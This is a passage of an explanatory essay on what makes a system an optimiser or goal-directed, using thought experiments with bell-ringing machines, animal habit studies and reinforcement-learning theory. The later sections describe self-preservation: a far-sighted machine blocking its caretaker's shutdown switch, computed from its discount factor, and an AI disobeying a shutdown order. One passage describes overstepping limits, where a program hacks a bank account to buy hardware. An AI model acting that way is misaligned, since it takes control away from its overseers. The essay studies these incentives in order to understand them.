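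A system can also score well on an outcome that has no influence on its choice. For actions with uncertain results, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) averages the optimisation power of the outcomes an action might produce. In the worn-rope example, pulling rings the bell with probability 0.6 and using the hammer rings it with probability 0.9. If the other six movements never ring it, a random movement does so with probability (0.6 + 0.9) ÷ 8, or about 0.19. Ringing the bell then counts as about 2.4 bits of optimisation. Using the hammer averages 0.9 × 2.4, or about 2.2 bits, and pulling averages 0.6 × 2.4, or about 1.4 bits. So the act-by-act machine is much better than chance at ringing the bell.

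Yudkowsky has a further condition that deals with such cases. Calling something an optimiser should make its behaviour easier to predict, and no description that avoids talk of optimisation should work better. If a coin always lands heads, for example, we gain nothing by saying that it wants to. The reflex machine and the act-by-act machine both fail this test, because "it pulls whenever it can reach the rope" describes them well enough. The outcome machine passes, because no equally simple rule about movements covers the rope, the hammer and the pedal.

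This condition depends on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict humans the way we predict the moving parts of a machine, without thinking of them as optimisers. Filan is uncomfortable with that because he thinks a system can be an optimiser even if someone with its source code can easily predict what it will do.

The number of bits also depends on the observer. If we divided the same range of movements into sixteen equally likely kinds, only one of them a pull, a pull would score 4 bits instead of 3. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair says there is not always a clear, objective baseline, and the more one assumes about a system in advance, the less surprising its results become. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* complained that an optimisation algorithm would then stop being one for the programmer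 who wrote it, since she knows where it will end up. Another replied that the measure is how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present. The algorithm is still optimising even if knowing how it works makes the result less surprising.

### Moving the machine away from the rope

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses recovery from disturbance as the test. Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so if something disturbs it. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate is an example. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program corrects the new number and still reaches the right answer. A satellite is not an optimising system, because it doesn't return to its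 original orbit after something knocks it into a different one.

Suppose someone wheels each bell machine to the far corner of the room. The outcome machine comes back to the rope, or finds another way to ring the bell. The lifetime machine comes back too, because it can't make any pulls from the corner. The reflex machine stands still because its sensor no longer detects a rope. The act-by-act machine gives every movement available in the corner a score of 0, because none of them is a pull. Rolling back towards the rope would make a pull possible later, but it scores no higher than any other movement.

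After a smaller push that leaves the rope within reach, all four machines pull again. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree, so we can say the reflex machine and the act-by-act machine optimise weakly, over a very small basin. They belong in the same class as a ball in a valley, which rolls back to the bottom after a push but stops if it meets a barrier. A robot that wanted the ball at the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so Flint says the valley with the robot is the more robust system.

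The act-by-act machine would have a much larger basin if the engineer also gave a score of 0.5 to any movement towards the rope. It would then return from the corner, although it would still score only its present movement and would not predict any future pull. If there were a fence in the way, it would get stuck, because going around would mean moving away from the rope for a while. The outcome machine would go around. So a system that scores only its actions can meet Flint's definition to a considerable degree if its designer has chosen the scores well, but it fails when it meets an obstacle that the designer didn't anticipate.

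Flint's definition also applies to the whole room, not to the machine alone. If a caretaker who likes the sound of the bell wheels the act-by-act machine back to the rope every night, the room recovers from many disturbances, so it is an optimising system, even though the machine hasn't changed. Flint thinks there may be no answer to which part of such a system is doing the optimising, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He would ask whether the person and the economy together form an optimising system, rather than whether a liver is an optimiser. The bottle with its cap isn't an optimising system, because water that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

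This makes the definition less useful to someone who wants to know, before running a program, whether it is dangerous. Filan wanted a definition that would let people answer this from the program's mechanism. In a later review of *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

### Actions that begin with "A"

A system can search for the best action by some measure without seeming to have a goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah writes that an agent is intuitively goal-directed if it searches over actions and picks the one that best achieves some measure of "goodness", but he makes an exception for an agent that picks actions whose names begin with the letter "A". He also thinks search isn't necessary for goal-directedness, since many humans are goal-directed without a goal built into their brains that they use to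 choose actions.

One commenter suspected that the letter-A agent is an exception only because its score depends on what we call the actions. If we renamed "approach" as "come near", the agent would stop choosing it, even though the movement would be the same. The commenter proposed excluding scores that depend on names, and asked whether any remaining system runs a search without being goal-directed.

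The act-by-act machine seems to be an example. It selects a physical kind of movement, so it would keep making that movement no matter what we called it. Someone could reply that the machine has a goal, which is to pull now. But Shah wants the word "goal" to help predict what an agent will do in new situations, and he doesn't count following a particular policy as a goal. He admits he has no theoretical way to draw this line.

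He illustrates the predictive use of goals with two programs that play noughts and crosses. The first works out its best move from the rules, and the second looks up each move in a table. Under the normal rules they play identically. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone. When the engineer moves the bell's connection from the rope to the pedal, the outcome machine adapts like the first program. The act-by-act machine fails like the second, even though it runs a search.

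Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) breaks goal-directed agency down into six abilities, each a matter of degree:

- *Self-awareness*: understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning*: considering many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes.
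- *Scale*: being sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods.
- *Coherence*: being internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- *Flexibility*: adapting its plans when circumstances change.

The act-by-act machine does well only on coherence, because it has a single fixed preference and nothing inside it that conflicts with that preference. It compares single movements and ignores their results. The reflex machine does even worse, and Ngo says much the same of a calculator, which probably has none of the six traits.

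The lifetime machine needs at least some of all six. It has to understand that it is part of the world, because it can't pull the rope if it has been destroyed. The outcome machine may have less, since its goal might be only that the bell sounds in the next minute. So on this list, a machine that values only its own pulls can be more of an agent than one that values a sound in the outside world.

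Ngo developed the list partly because he was dissatisfied with Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It relies on explicit representation, and it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also doesn't distinguish a goal-directed planner, such as a human, from a simple local procedure such as gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard method of training neural networks, and it adjusts a network in small steps that reduce its errors. The act-by-act machine adds to this second complaint because its procedure is even simpler, consisting of a single check of a short list.

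### Optimising over actions and optimising the world

The act-by-act machine counts as an optimiser under some of these definitions and not others because people use "optimiser" for two different things. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, separates them in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). In one sense, an optimiser is a system that runs an optimisation algorithm, such as a program that solves equations for a company's delivery schedule. In the other, it is a system that reliably pushes its environment in a certain direction, as humans do. A system can be either one without being the other. If someone connected the scheduling program's output to a robot's motors, the robot would probably not push the world in any particular direction. A simple learning program that records in a table how well each action has worked will eventually steer its environment without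 running any internal optimisation algorithm.

Abram Demski draws a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A *selection* process can try many options and get feedback on each before choosing one, whereas a *control* process gets only one path through the world, and every step affects the outcome. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without searching through options. A chess program does both, since it searches through possible moves to control a real game. The act-by-act machine is close to a pure case of selection. It can check the score of every movement very easily and without error, but what the chosen movement does in the room doesn't affect the score.

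The table shows how the four machines fare under each definition. The figures in bits measure success at making the bell sound, for one step with eight equally likely movements.

| Machine | Searches internally | Bits before rewiring | Bits after rewiring | Returns from the far corner | Ngo's six abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | No | 3 | 0 | No | Almost none |
| Act-by-act | Yes | 3 | 0 | No | Mainly coherence |
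| Lifetime | Yes | 3 | 0 | Yes | All six |
| Outcome | Yes | 3 | 3 | Yes, or rings the bell another way | Most; scale depends on how far ahead it looks |

The lifetime machine's score of zero covers only its effect on the bell, so the machine may still influence the world in other ways. When ranked by total pulls, it scored 9 bits with the frayed rope. The act-by-act machine optimises its choice of movement, but any effect it has on the bell depends on how someone has connected the bell to the rope.

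One commenter on *Two senses of "optimizer"* rejected its distinction, arguing that every system that runs an optimisation algorithm also optimises its environment, because every algorithm runs on a physical computer and so every search changes the physical world. Skalse replied by comparing a computer that solves equations very quickly with one that solves equations and also tries to stop people from turning it off. Both are physical, but only the second steers what happens around it, and it need not be better at solving equations.

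A more specific objection concerns how the score is determined. Another commenter imagined a system that searches for the program that solves a problem fastest. One candidate might use the computer's circuits to send radio signals to a nearby router, get into a bank account through the internet, and order better hardware. If this produced the answer sooner, the search could select that program. The commenter suggested using a fixed formula to estimate each program's speed instead of measuring its running time. The act-by-act machine already has this kind of protection, because it gives a pull a score of 1 whatever happens afterwards. It would lose that protection if the engineer made the score depend on a later measurement, such as a reading from a sensor on the rope.

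Arguments about dangerous AI usually require a system that optimises the world. Skalse criticises a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for moving without explanation from software that searches for solutions to a system that optimises the world. Bostrom describes software that searches in increasingly sophisticated ways, and suggests that it might come up with a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that a more powerful search doesn't by itself lead a system to choose outputs for their effects on the world.

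Ngo similarly limits the argument that many different goals lead an agent to seek power. It applies only to agents whose final goals are large enough in scale for power to help, and which will pursue power even when this leads to extreme outcomes. The act-by-act machine has no such goal, however well it searches. But Ngo also notes that an AI system could have power as a final goal without having many of the six abilities, and that people could give power to a system that never sought it.

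## How can an observer tell whether a system acts for its effects?

All four bell machines pull the rope on an ordinary morning, so an observer cannot tell them apart just by watching. She has to change either what the action brings about, for example by detaching the rope from the bell, or the value the system assigns to the result. A system that acts for the result and has information about the change should then behave differently, while one that acts for some other reason should carry on as before.

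Psychologists have used both tests on rats since around 1980 to find out whether a rat presses a lever to get food or only out of habit. AI safety researchers have since stated a similar test in the mathematics of cause and effect, and some have tried to measure goal-directedness in language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

### Food that made the rat ill

*Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes the experiments by Adams and Dickinson that established the method, called *outcome devaluation*. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make it dislike the food by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Finally, they return the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

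Withholding food in the last step matters because a rat that received nauseating food after each press would soon press less, even if it had never known what the lever produced. When no food arrives, the rat can respond to the food's change in value only by combining two things it learned separately: that the lever yields this food and that the food is now unpleasant.

Illness could also make a rat less active in general. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes how Adams and Dickinson dealt with this in 1981. Their rats earned one food by pressing and received a different food whatever they did. The rats pressed significantly less after the experimenters spoiled the earned food than after they spoiled the free food.

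In 1982 Adams tested the common belief that practice turns actions into habits. Rats earned either 100 or 500 rewards, one for each lever press, and half of each group then acquired an aversion to the food. Among the rats with 100 rewards, those with the aversion pressed significantly less than those without it. Among the rats with 500, both halves pressed at comparable rates, so the long-trained rats with the aversion went on working for food they no longer wanted. When the lever delivered food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less in both groups, which shows that the long-trained rats had acquired the aversion too.

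The number of presses only partly explained the habit. Adams trained other rats to press the lever about 500 times for only 100 rewards. Rats trained over two days remained sensitive to the value of the food, but those trained over ten days did not. In another experiment, one group received much of its food free, with the lever out of reach, and made no more rewarded presses than a lightly trained group. The group given free food still became insensitive to the food's value, which suggests that long exposure to the food contributes to the habit.

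Dickinson and colleagues also changed the effect of pressing a lever. In 1998 they trained rats to press two levers for pellets until each rat had earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each lever. They then delivered sugar solution at random times, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training learned to press that lever less, while the rats with more training kept pressing it.

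Not every experiment produced habits in this way. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several actions with several kinds of food, and found that the rats stayed sensitive to the food's value even after long training. Klossek and colleagues examined whether choice explains this, using 42 children aged three and four. The children touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to start cartoon clips, with one butterfly for each of two cartoons. Half the children saw both butterflies on every trial and could choose between them, while the others saw one at a time. The experimenters then made one cartoon boring by playing its three clips five times.

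In the test that followed, both butterflies appeared but neither started a clip. The children who had learned with a choice preferred the butterfly for the fresher cartoon. The other children showed no such preference, although their training had lasted only about six minutes. So a system can fail a devaluation test without having been trained over hundreds of repetitions.

The long-trained rat looks like the reflex machine, because the sight of the lever seems enough to make it press, but the act-by-act machine would behave the same way in this experiment. A rat that had come to enjoy pressing would also continue after the food had lost its value. Devaluation can show that an animal isn't working for the food, but showing that it is acting out of habit takes other evidence.

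### Five attempts to create a habit in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks over three days were less sensitive to the snacks' value than people who had practised for one day. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) called this the only demonstration of the effect in humans and described five new experiments, the last two of which repeated Tricomi's procedure.

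| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected one electrode |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost the player points |
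| Press keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |
| Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74% on the side with the disconnected electrode and by 2% on the other side. De Wit and colleagues looked for a smaller difference after longer training but found no convincing evidence of one in any experiment. The noise experiment came closest, but the people with the most training in it were, if anything, more sensitive than those with a medium amount. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as probable if extra training made no difference to sensitivity as if it did.

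De Wit and colleagues do not conclude that people lack habits. Their participants made some responses for devalued outcomes, especially in the snack experiments. Longer training might have produced a difference, since one diary study found that a new everyday habit takes 66 days on average to form. Or training may have built habits that healthy adults who were paying attention could easily override. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, and the stress may have made their habits harder to override.

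Because people can override habits, the test can't show whether someone who keeps pressing for an unwanted snack has a strong habit or poor control over an ordinary one. Earlier studies found that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder respond more than other people for devalued outcomes. De Wit and colleagues think this may reflect weaker goal-directed control rather than stronger habits.

A later study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, reports that longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation when people trained by playing a phone game in daily life. But the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, despite receiving more training and more rewards. The alternative test, in which responding prevents the reward, has not solved the problem, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded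 contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

The experiments on people therefore support the logic of the test better than any particular account of practice. People nearly always adjusted when a result lost its value, as one would expect if they were acting for the result. It is much harder to explain why someone doesn't adjust.

### Cutting the rope

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent by this kind of adjustment. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper contrasts a company that sets a price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the company knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably set a different price. The rock would stay the same size even if the pipe were wider.

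Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can head left or right across ice. It reaches the square it is heading for with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. By heading right, the mouse finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and by heading left it does so with probability 0.30. If someone changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these two results swap places, and a mouse that has learned about the change will head left. It should also head left if the cheese stays put but the ice starts to send it the wrong way three times in four.

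Kenton and colleagues add two tests that show what the system is adapting for. The first checks whether the mouse values its position for its own sake. An experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it is. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. The second checks whether a choice is a response to its effects at all. The experimenter cuts the choice off from everything it would normally influence. If the system still responds to changes further along the causal chain, something other than the choice's effects must be causing the response.

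Suppose the engineer cuts the bell rope one night, well above the machines' reach, and ties the lower part to a beam so that it still moves when a machine pulls it. A hammer lies near the bell. If she doesn't tell the machines, all four will pull in the morning, including the outcome machine, which still expects a sound. An observer therefore can't tell from this what the machines are acting for. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that come after an agent has settled on its policy from changes that it can take into account, and their test requires the second kind.

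She then lets the machines detect the cut. Only the outcome machine changes its behaviour, as it did when she connected the bell to a pedal, and this time it picks up the hammer.

To find out which effect the outcome machine aims at, she can test each effect in the chain. The bell normally wakes the village, so she soundproofs the tower. If the machine still switches between rope and hammer depending on which one rings the bell, it is aiming at the sound and not at waking anyone. She can also test whether it aims at moving the rope. With the rope cut, she jams the beam so that the rope can't move at all. The machine's behaviour doesn't change, which shows that it moved the rope only to make the sound.

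Telling the remaining three machines apart requires different changes. Suppose the engineer reconnects the rope and adds a catch that locks it for the rest of the day after any pull before noon. A machine that pulls at nine gets one pull, while a machine that waits until noon might get two hundred. The lifetime machine waits once it has learned about the catch, but the act-by-act and reflex machines both pull at nine.

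An observer can tell the reflex machine from the act-by-act machine by swapping the wires to the motor, so that the command that used to produce a pull now produces a push. The reflex machine sends the same command as before and pushes. The act-by-act machine scores movements, so it has to predict which command will produce which movement. If it can learn about the swap, it will send the other command and pull.

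| Change, once the machine can learn of it | Reflex | Act-by-act | Lifetime | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rope no longer reaches the bell | Pulls | Pulls | Pulls | Uses the hammer |
| A pull before noon locks the rope | Pulls | Pulls | Waits until noon | Pulls or uses the hammer |
| The motor's wires change places | Pushes | Pulls, by a new command | Pulls, by a new command | Pulls by a new command, or uses the hammer |

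Oddly, whether the act-by-act machine in the wire test meets the definition of an agent depends on what counts as its action. It is an agent if its action is the motor command, because it adapts when a command has different effects, but not if its action is the pull. Kenton and colleagues' method needs an experimenter to choose in advance which variables to measure and change, and that choice determines whether this machine counts as an agent.

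The answer also depends on whether we include the process that created the system. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. After training, the program's policy is frozen and won't generally adapt if its actions start to have different effects. But training with those effects would have produced a different policy, so the policy and its training process together count as an agent.

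The reflex machine is like the thermostat. An engineer who knew the rope would be cut would have wired the machine to swing a hammer. An observer who is allowed to rebuild the machine after each change will see it adapt every time, and may mistake the engineer's purpose for the machine's.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

A test that sorts systems into agents and non-agents doesn't say how strongly a system is directed at anything. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that compares two ways in which a policy π might have arisen. Someone might have picked it at random from all possible policies. Or they might have made up a random reward function, for states of the world or for moves, and then picked a policy that does nearly as well as possible by that function. The goal-directedness of the policy is

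G(π) = P(π | picked to suit a random reward function) ÷ P(π | picked at random).

For example, suppose a bell machine can be only at the rope or in the far corner, and at each step it can stay or cross to the other place. This gives four possible policies, so a random pick selects each with probability 1/4. If each place is then given a random reward, the best policy is to go to the place with the higher reward and stay there. The rope and the corner are each the better place half the time, so going to the rope and staying there scores ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, as does going to the corner and staying there. Always staying where it has been put and always crossing both score 0, because neither policy is best for any unequal pair of rewards.

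The outcome machine and the lifetime machine, which return from the far corner, score 2, and the other two score 0.

These scores depend on attaching rewards to places, but Xu and Rivera also allow rewards for moves. Suppose each of the four moves has its own random reward, and the chooser considers only the move it is making. At either place, staying and crossing are then equally likely to have the higher reward. Each policy therefore has a probability of 1/4 however it arose, and all of them score exactly 1. A measure of this kind can detect goal-directedness only to the extent that its reward functions leave some behaviour unrewarded, for the same reason that a utility function that can be fitted to any behaviour predicts nothing.

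A system can also get its score by accident. If the floor slopes towards the rope, an empty trolley will roll there from the corner, stay, and score 2. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier measure by Orseau and others, which likewise considers only what a system actually does. In their own test, an observer would tilt the floor the other way. The trolley would then roll into the corner, while the outcome machine would drive uphill to the rope.

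For larger worlds, Xu and Rivera train a classifier, a program that estimates the probability p that a policy came from a reward function. If both origins are equally likely beforehand, G is p ÷ (1 − p), so p = 2/3 gives G = 2, the score in the bell room. They tried this on 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that looked more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and tended to pass through states with more options.

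### Measuring language models

Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained versions of it further on mathematics problems, giving some a training signal for every token (a fragment of text), others for ten tokens per sequence, and others for only one, chosen at random. The sparse signal was meant to resemble a reward function that gives reward in only a few states, which favours looking far ahead. They then applied a classifier to the models' internal activity. On models trained with a different set of problems, it gave the highest scores to those trained on one token per sequence, lower scores to those trained on ten, and the lowest to those trained on every token.

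This shows that a classifier can detect the effects of a sparse training signal. It is weak evidence about goals, because the experiment didn't independently establish that the sparsely trained models planned further ahead or cared more about results. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that the ground truth is hard to establish.

A more behavioural approach starts from what a model is able to do. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) ask to what extent models use their capabilities towards a given goal. Testers can estimate those capabilities from smaller parts of a task, predict how well the model would do if it used them fully, and compare that prediction with how well it does. For example, a machine that can lift a hammer and hit a bell separately, but pulls a severed rope when asked to sound the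 bell, has abilities that it isn't using for the goal.

One commentator reads the results as showing that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored above 95% on such a measure, and that even the older GPT-4 scored above 70%. If so, the tasks leave little room to measure improvement in later, stronger models.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an analysis of a model's internal representations. As a case study, it compares a language model's moves towards a goal on a grid with the best possible moves. The model's performance depended on the grid's difficulty, but held up when the grid changed in ways that left the difficulty the same. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the goal's location rather than repeating a memorised route.

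Both evaluations measure pursuit of an assigned goal. A high score shows that the model can organise its behaviour around an outcome when asked to, but not whether it would pursue any outcome without being asked. A low score is also ambiguous, because a system may neglect the assigned goal while pursuing another. If someone asked the lifetime machine to sound the bell with the hammer, it would keep pulling the severed rope and score badly, although it plans further ahead than most systems that would score well.

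### Why a system might carry on

A system that doesn't respond to a change may not have detected it. An outcome machine with a broken microphone will keep pulling a severed rope indefinitely. Adams guarded against a similar possibility by checking that the long-trained rats had acquired the aversion, and de Wit and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had understood that the shock or noise would no longer come. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the devaluation is deficient.

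The system may also be unable to do anything else. If the outcome machine's arm can only move up and down, it can't use the hammer, even if it has learned that the rope is useless. Even with a more flexible arm, it may have nothing to gain by stopping. When no movement will sound the bell and pulling has no drawback, all movements are equally good by its standard, so it may keep pulling. Kenton and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that agents choose among equally good policies in a fixed order. An experimenter can avoid it by offering a better alternative or by penalising the useless action, as the coin experiment did by deducting points. In the snack experiments, an unnecessary press took only a little effort, which may be part of the reason people made so many.

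A system that keeps acting after an outcome loses its value may still know that its action produces that outcome, but not be using that knowledge. Nelson describes an experiment in which Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in overtrained rats. The rats became sensitive to the value of the food again. Apparently they had still known what the lever did, but something in their brains had stopped that knowledge from guiding their behaviour. So if a system doesn't respond to outcomes under one set of conditions, that is poor evidence that it can't respond to them under others.

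A system that aims at an outcome is hardest to detect when nobody has thought to change that outcome. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can identify a decision only if the experimenter can change which policy is best for the agent. An observer could cut the rope, muffle the bell and move the hammer every day for a year, and the lifetime machine and the act-by-act machine would both keep pulling. She would see a difference only when a pull put later pulls at risk.

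## When does enjoying an action become a plan to keep doing it?

Later pulls are most at risk when someone threatens the machine itself. Suppose a caretaker is about to switch the machine off for good at the end of this step. The machine can prevent this only by using the step to block the switch, which leaves it no time to pull. A pull is worth 1 and blocking is worth 0.

The act-by-act machine scores pulling as 1 and not pulling as 0, so it pulls, and then the caretaker switches it off. It scores a last pull the same as any other.

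### One pull against all the later ones

The lifetime machine also counts the pulls it could make afterwards. Let d be its discount factor. If it pulls now, it gets 1 and nothing more. If it blocks the switch, it gets 0 now and can pull at every later step. The next pull counts for d, the one after that for d², and so on:

S = d + d² + d³ + …

Multiplying S by d gives the same series without its first term, so S − dS = d, and therefore

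S = d ÷ (1 − d).

Blocking wins when d ÷ (1 − d) is greater than 1, which happens when d is above 1/2.

| Discount factor | Value of pulling now | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Pull |
| 0.3 | 1 | About 0.43 | Pull |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | Block |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | Block |

Without discounting, the sum is infinite unless the machine eventually stops running. If it could run for N steps in total, including the present one, blocking would leave N − 1 pulls, which is better than a single pull when N exceeds 2. With N = 3, for example, the machine would forgo one pull now to get two later.

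Blocking can be worth trying even when it might fail. If it succeeds with probability p, its value is p × d ÷ (1 − d), so at d = 0.9 the machine will try any method with a better than one-in-nine chance of success. If securing the switch takes k steps and the caretaker can't reach it in the meantime, the value of blocking is dᵏ ÷ (1 − d). At d = 0.9 the machine will work for up to 21 steps without a single pull, and at d = 0.99 for up to 458.

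A machine with d = 0.3 pulls and lets the caretaker switch it off, just as the act-by-act machine does, but it gives some weight to its future. Suppose it had a second arm and could block the switch while making a weaker pull worth 0.7. Blocking would then be worth 0.7 + 0.43 = 1.13, more than the 1 from a full pull, so it would block. The act-by-act machine would compare 0.7 with 1 and make the full pull. If blocking didn't weaken the pull, the act-by-act machine would score both options at 1. It would have no reason to prefer either, so its choice would depend on how its program breaks ties.

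### Staying on as a means

Both machines give a pull the same score, but only the lifetime machine counts future pulls when it chooses what to do now, so the outcome it pursues is its own continued activity.

The lifetime machine resists being switched off only when being off would reduce its total, so it doesn't value staying on for its own sake. If blocking the switch would tear off its only arm, it would gain no later pulls by resisting, so it would pull once more and let itself be switched off. If its motor were about to fail and the caretaker wanted to switch it off overnight to fit a new one, it would cooperate.

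Carlsmith makes the same distinction about an AI system that follows instructions. He wants the system to check whether an available action follows its instructions and to reject the action if it doesn't, even when obeying now will lead to a shutdown after which it can't obey anything. This is like refusing to tell one lie now even though five will follow. A system that tried to maximise its instruction-following over time would have a reason to disobey an order to shut down.

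Carlsmith also explains that the length of the horizon matters because a system that acquires power needs time to use it. The bell machine's threshold of 1/2 is a small example, since the machine gives up a pull today to block the switch and benefits only from tomorrow. The theorems on power-seeking extend such comparisons to many different goals.

### A ten-step dance

A pull fits into a single step, but many enjoyable actions take longer. Suppose a machine likes a ten-step dance, and scores a complete dance at 1 and a partial one at 0. Its caretaker plans to switch it off after the fourth step. If the dance allows pauses, the machine will pause to block the switch, because otherwise it would score 0. It then finishes the dance one step late, after which it no longer needs the switch blocked.

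An action that takes time therefore gives a system some of the lifetime machine's reasons. To finish a dance, the machine needs floor space, power and no interruptions. If it scores only the current dance, these reasons lapse when the dance ends, and a caretaker who waits until then can switch it off without resistance.

Whether the machine would protect its dance depends largely on what earns the score. If a dance is a strict sequence of ten movements, the machine couldn't reach for the switch during the dance without ending it. But a machine scored for completing a dance *at some time* could prepare before it starts. Without a deadline or a discount factor below 1, it would keep preparing as long as each extra step made an interruption even slightly less likely. To limit this, an engineer would have to score only a dance that begins now.

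The limit also weakens as the action gets longer. A machine doing a ten-million-step dance has reason to protect itself for almost the whole dance. If the dance lasts as long as the machine could run, there is never a convenient moment to switch it off, and for the caretaker it is hardly different from a lifetime machine.

### Going to the football game

People usually choose actions of this longer kind, such as going to a football game. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes gives this as an example of a concept that mixes present actions with expected results. He argues that people can recognise whether a plan fits such a concept and choose it for that reason.

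When a fan sets out for the station on Saturday morning to see a game, his trip is more than a walk he enjoys. His choice depends on a forecast that the game will be played, because if the club called it off, the same walk would no longer be part of going to it. He also wants to be at the game, not just to have the state of things it leaves on Sunday. A used ticket and a convincing false memory of the game would give him much the same Sunday, and he would feel cheated.

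While the plan lasts, he behaves much like someone who pursues an outcome. He takes the bus if there are no trains, and he argues with a steward who turns him away by mistake. After the final whistle, he has no reason to do either. He resembles the dancing machine, except that his action is less clearly defined. For example, it is unclear whether watching on a screen in the car park counts as going to the game. Byrnes regards how an AI system should handle situations where such a concept no longer clearly applies as a hard and open question.

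A fan who goes to games because he enjoys them might go on Saturday even with a fever. Another fan, who wants to attend as many games as he can in his life, might stay in bed and miss one game so as not to miss the next three. Both may enjoy the games equally, but only the second has a plan to keep going.

### What earns the reward, and how far ahead the learner looks

The same distinction appears in reinforcement learning, where the reward is a number that follows each action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), sets out the usual formulation. At each step the learner observes a state and takes an action, then receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. It tries to maximise the *return*:

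return = next reward + d × the reward after that + d² × the one after that + …

An engineer chooses what earns the reward, which could be a movement or a result, and separately sets d, which controls how much weight later rewards get. Sutton and Barto call a learner with d = 0 "myopic" because it maximises only the immediate reward.

| What earns the reward | d = 0 | d close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A pull | Pulls whenever it can, like the act-by-act machine | Protects its future pulls, like the lifetime machine |
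| The sound of the bell | Makes whichever movement is likeliest to sound the bell at this step | Protects its future chances to sound the bell |

So rewarding an action isn't enough to produce a system whose objective covers only its present action. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes the learner's goal as maximising cumulative reward in the long run, which fits the right-hand column better. If an engineer gives a reward of 1 for each pull and leaves a standard far-sighted method otherwise unchanged, they have specified the lifetime machine's objective, perhaps without meaning to.

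The engineer doesn't need to add a penalty for being switched off. The chapter represents the end of a task as a state that leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0 at every step, so a learner that receives 1 per step while running gets less reward if it ends up there. In some tasks, the engineer wants the learner to have this incentive to keep going. In one of the chapter's examples, a cart must keep a pole upright, and the reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls. Without discounting, the return is the number of steps before the fall, so the learner tries to keep the pole up for as long as possible.

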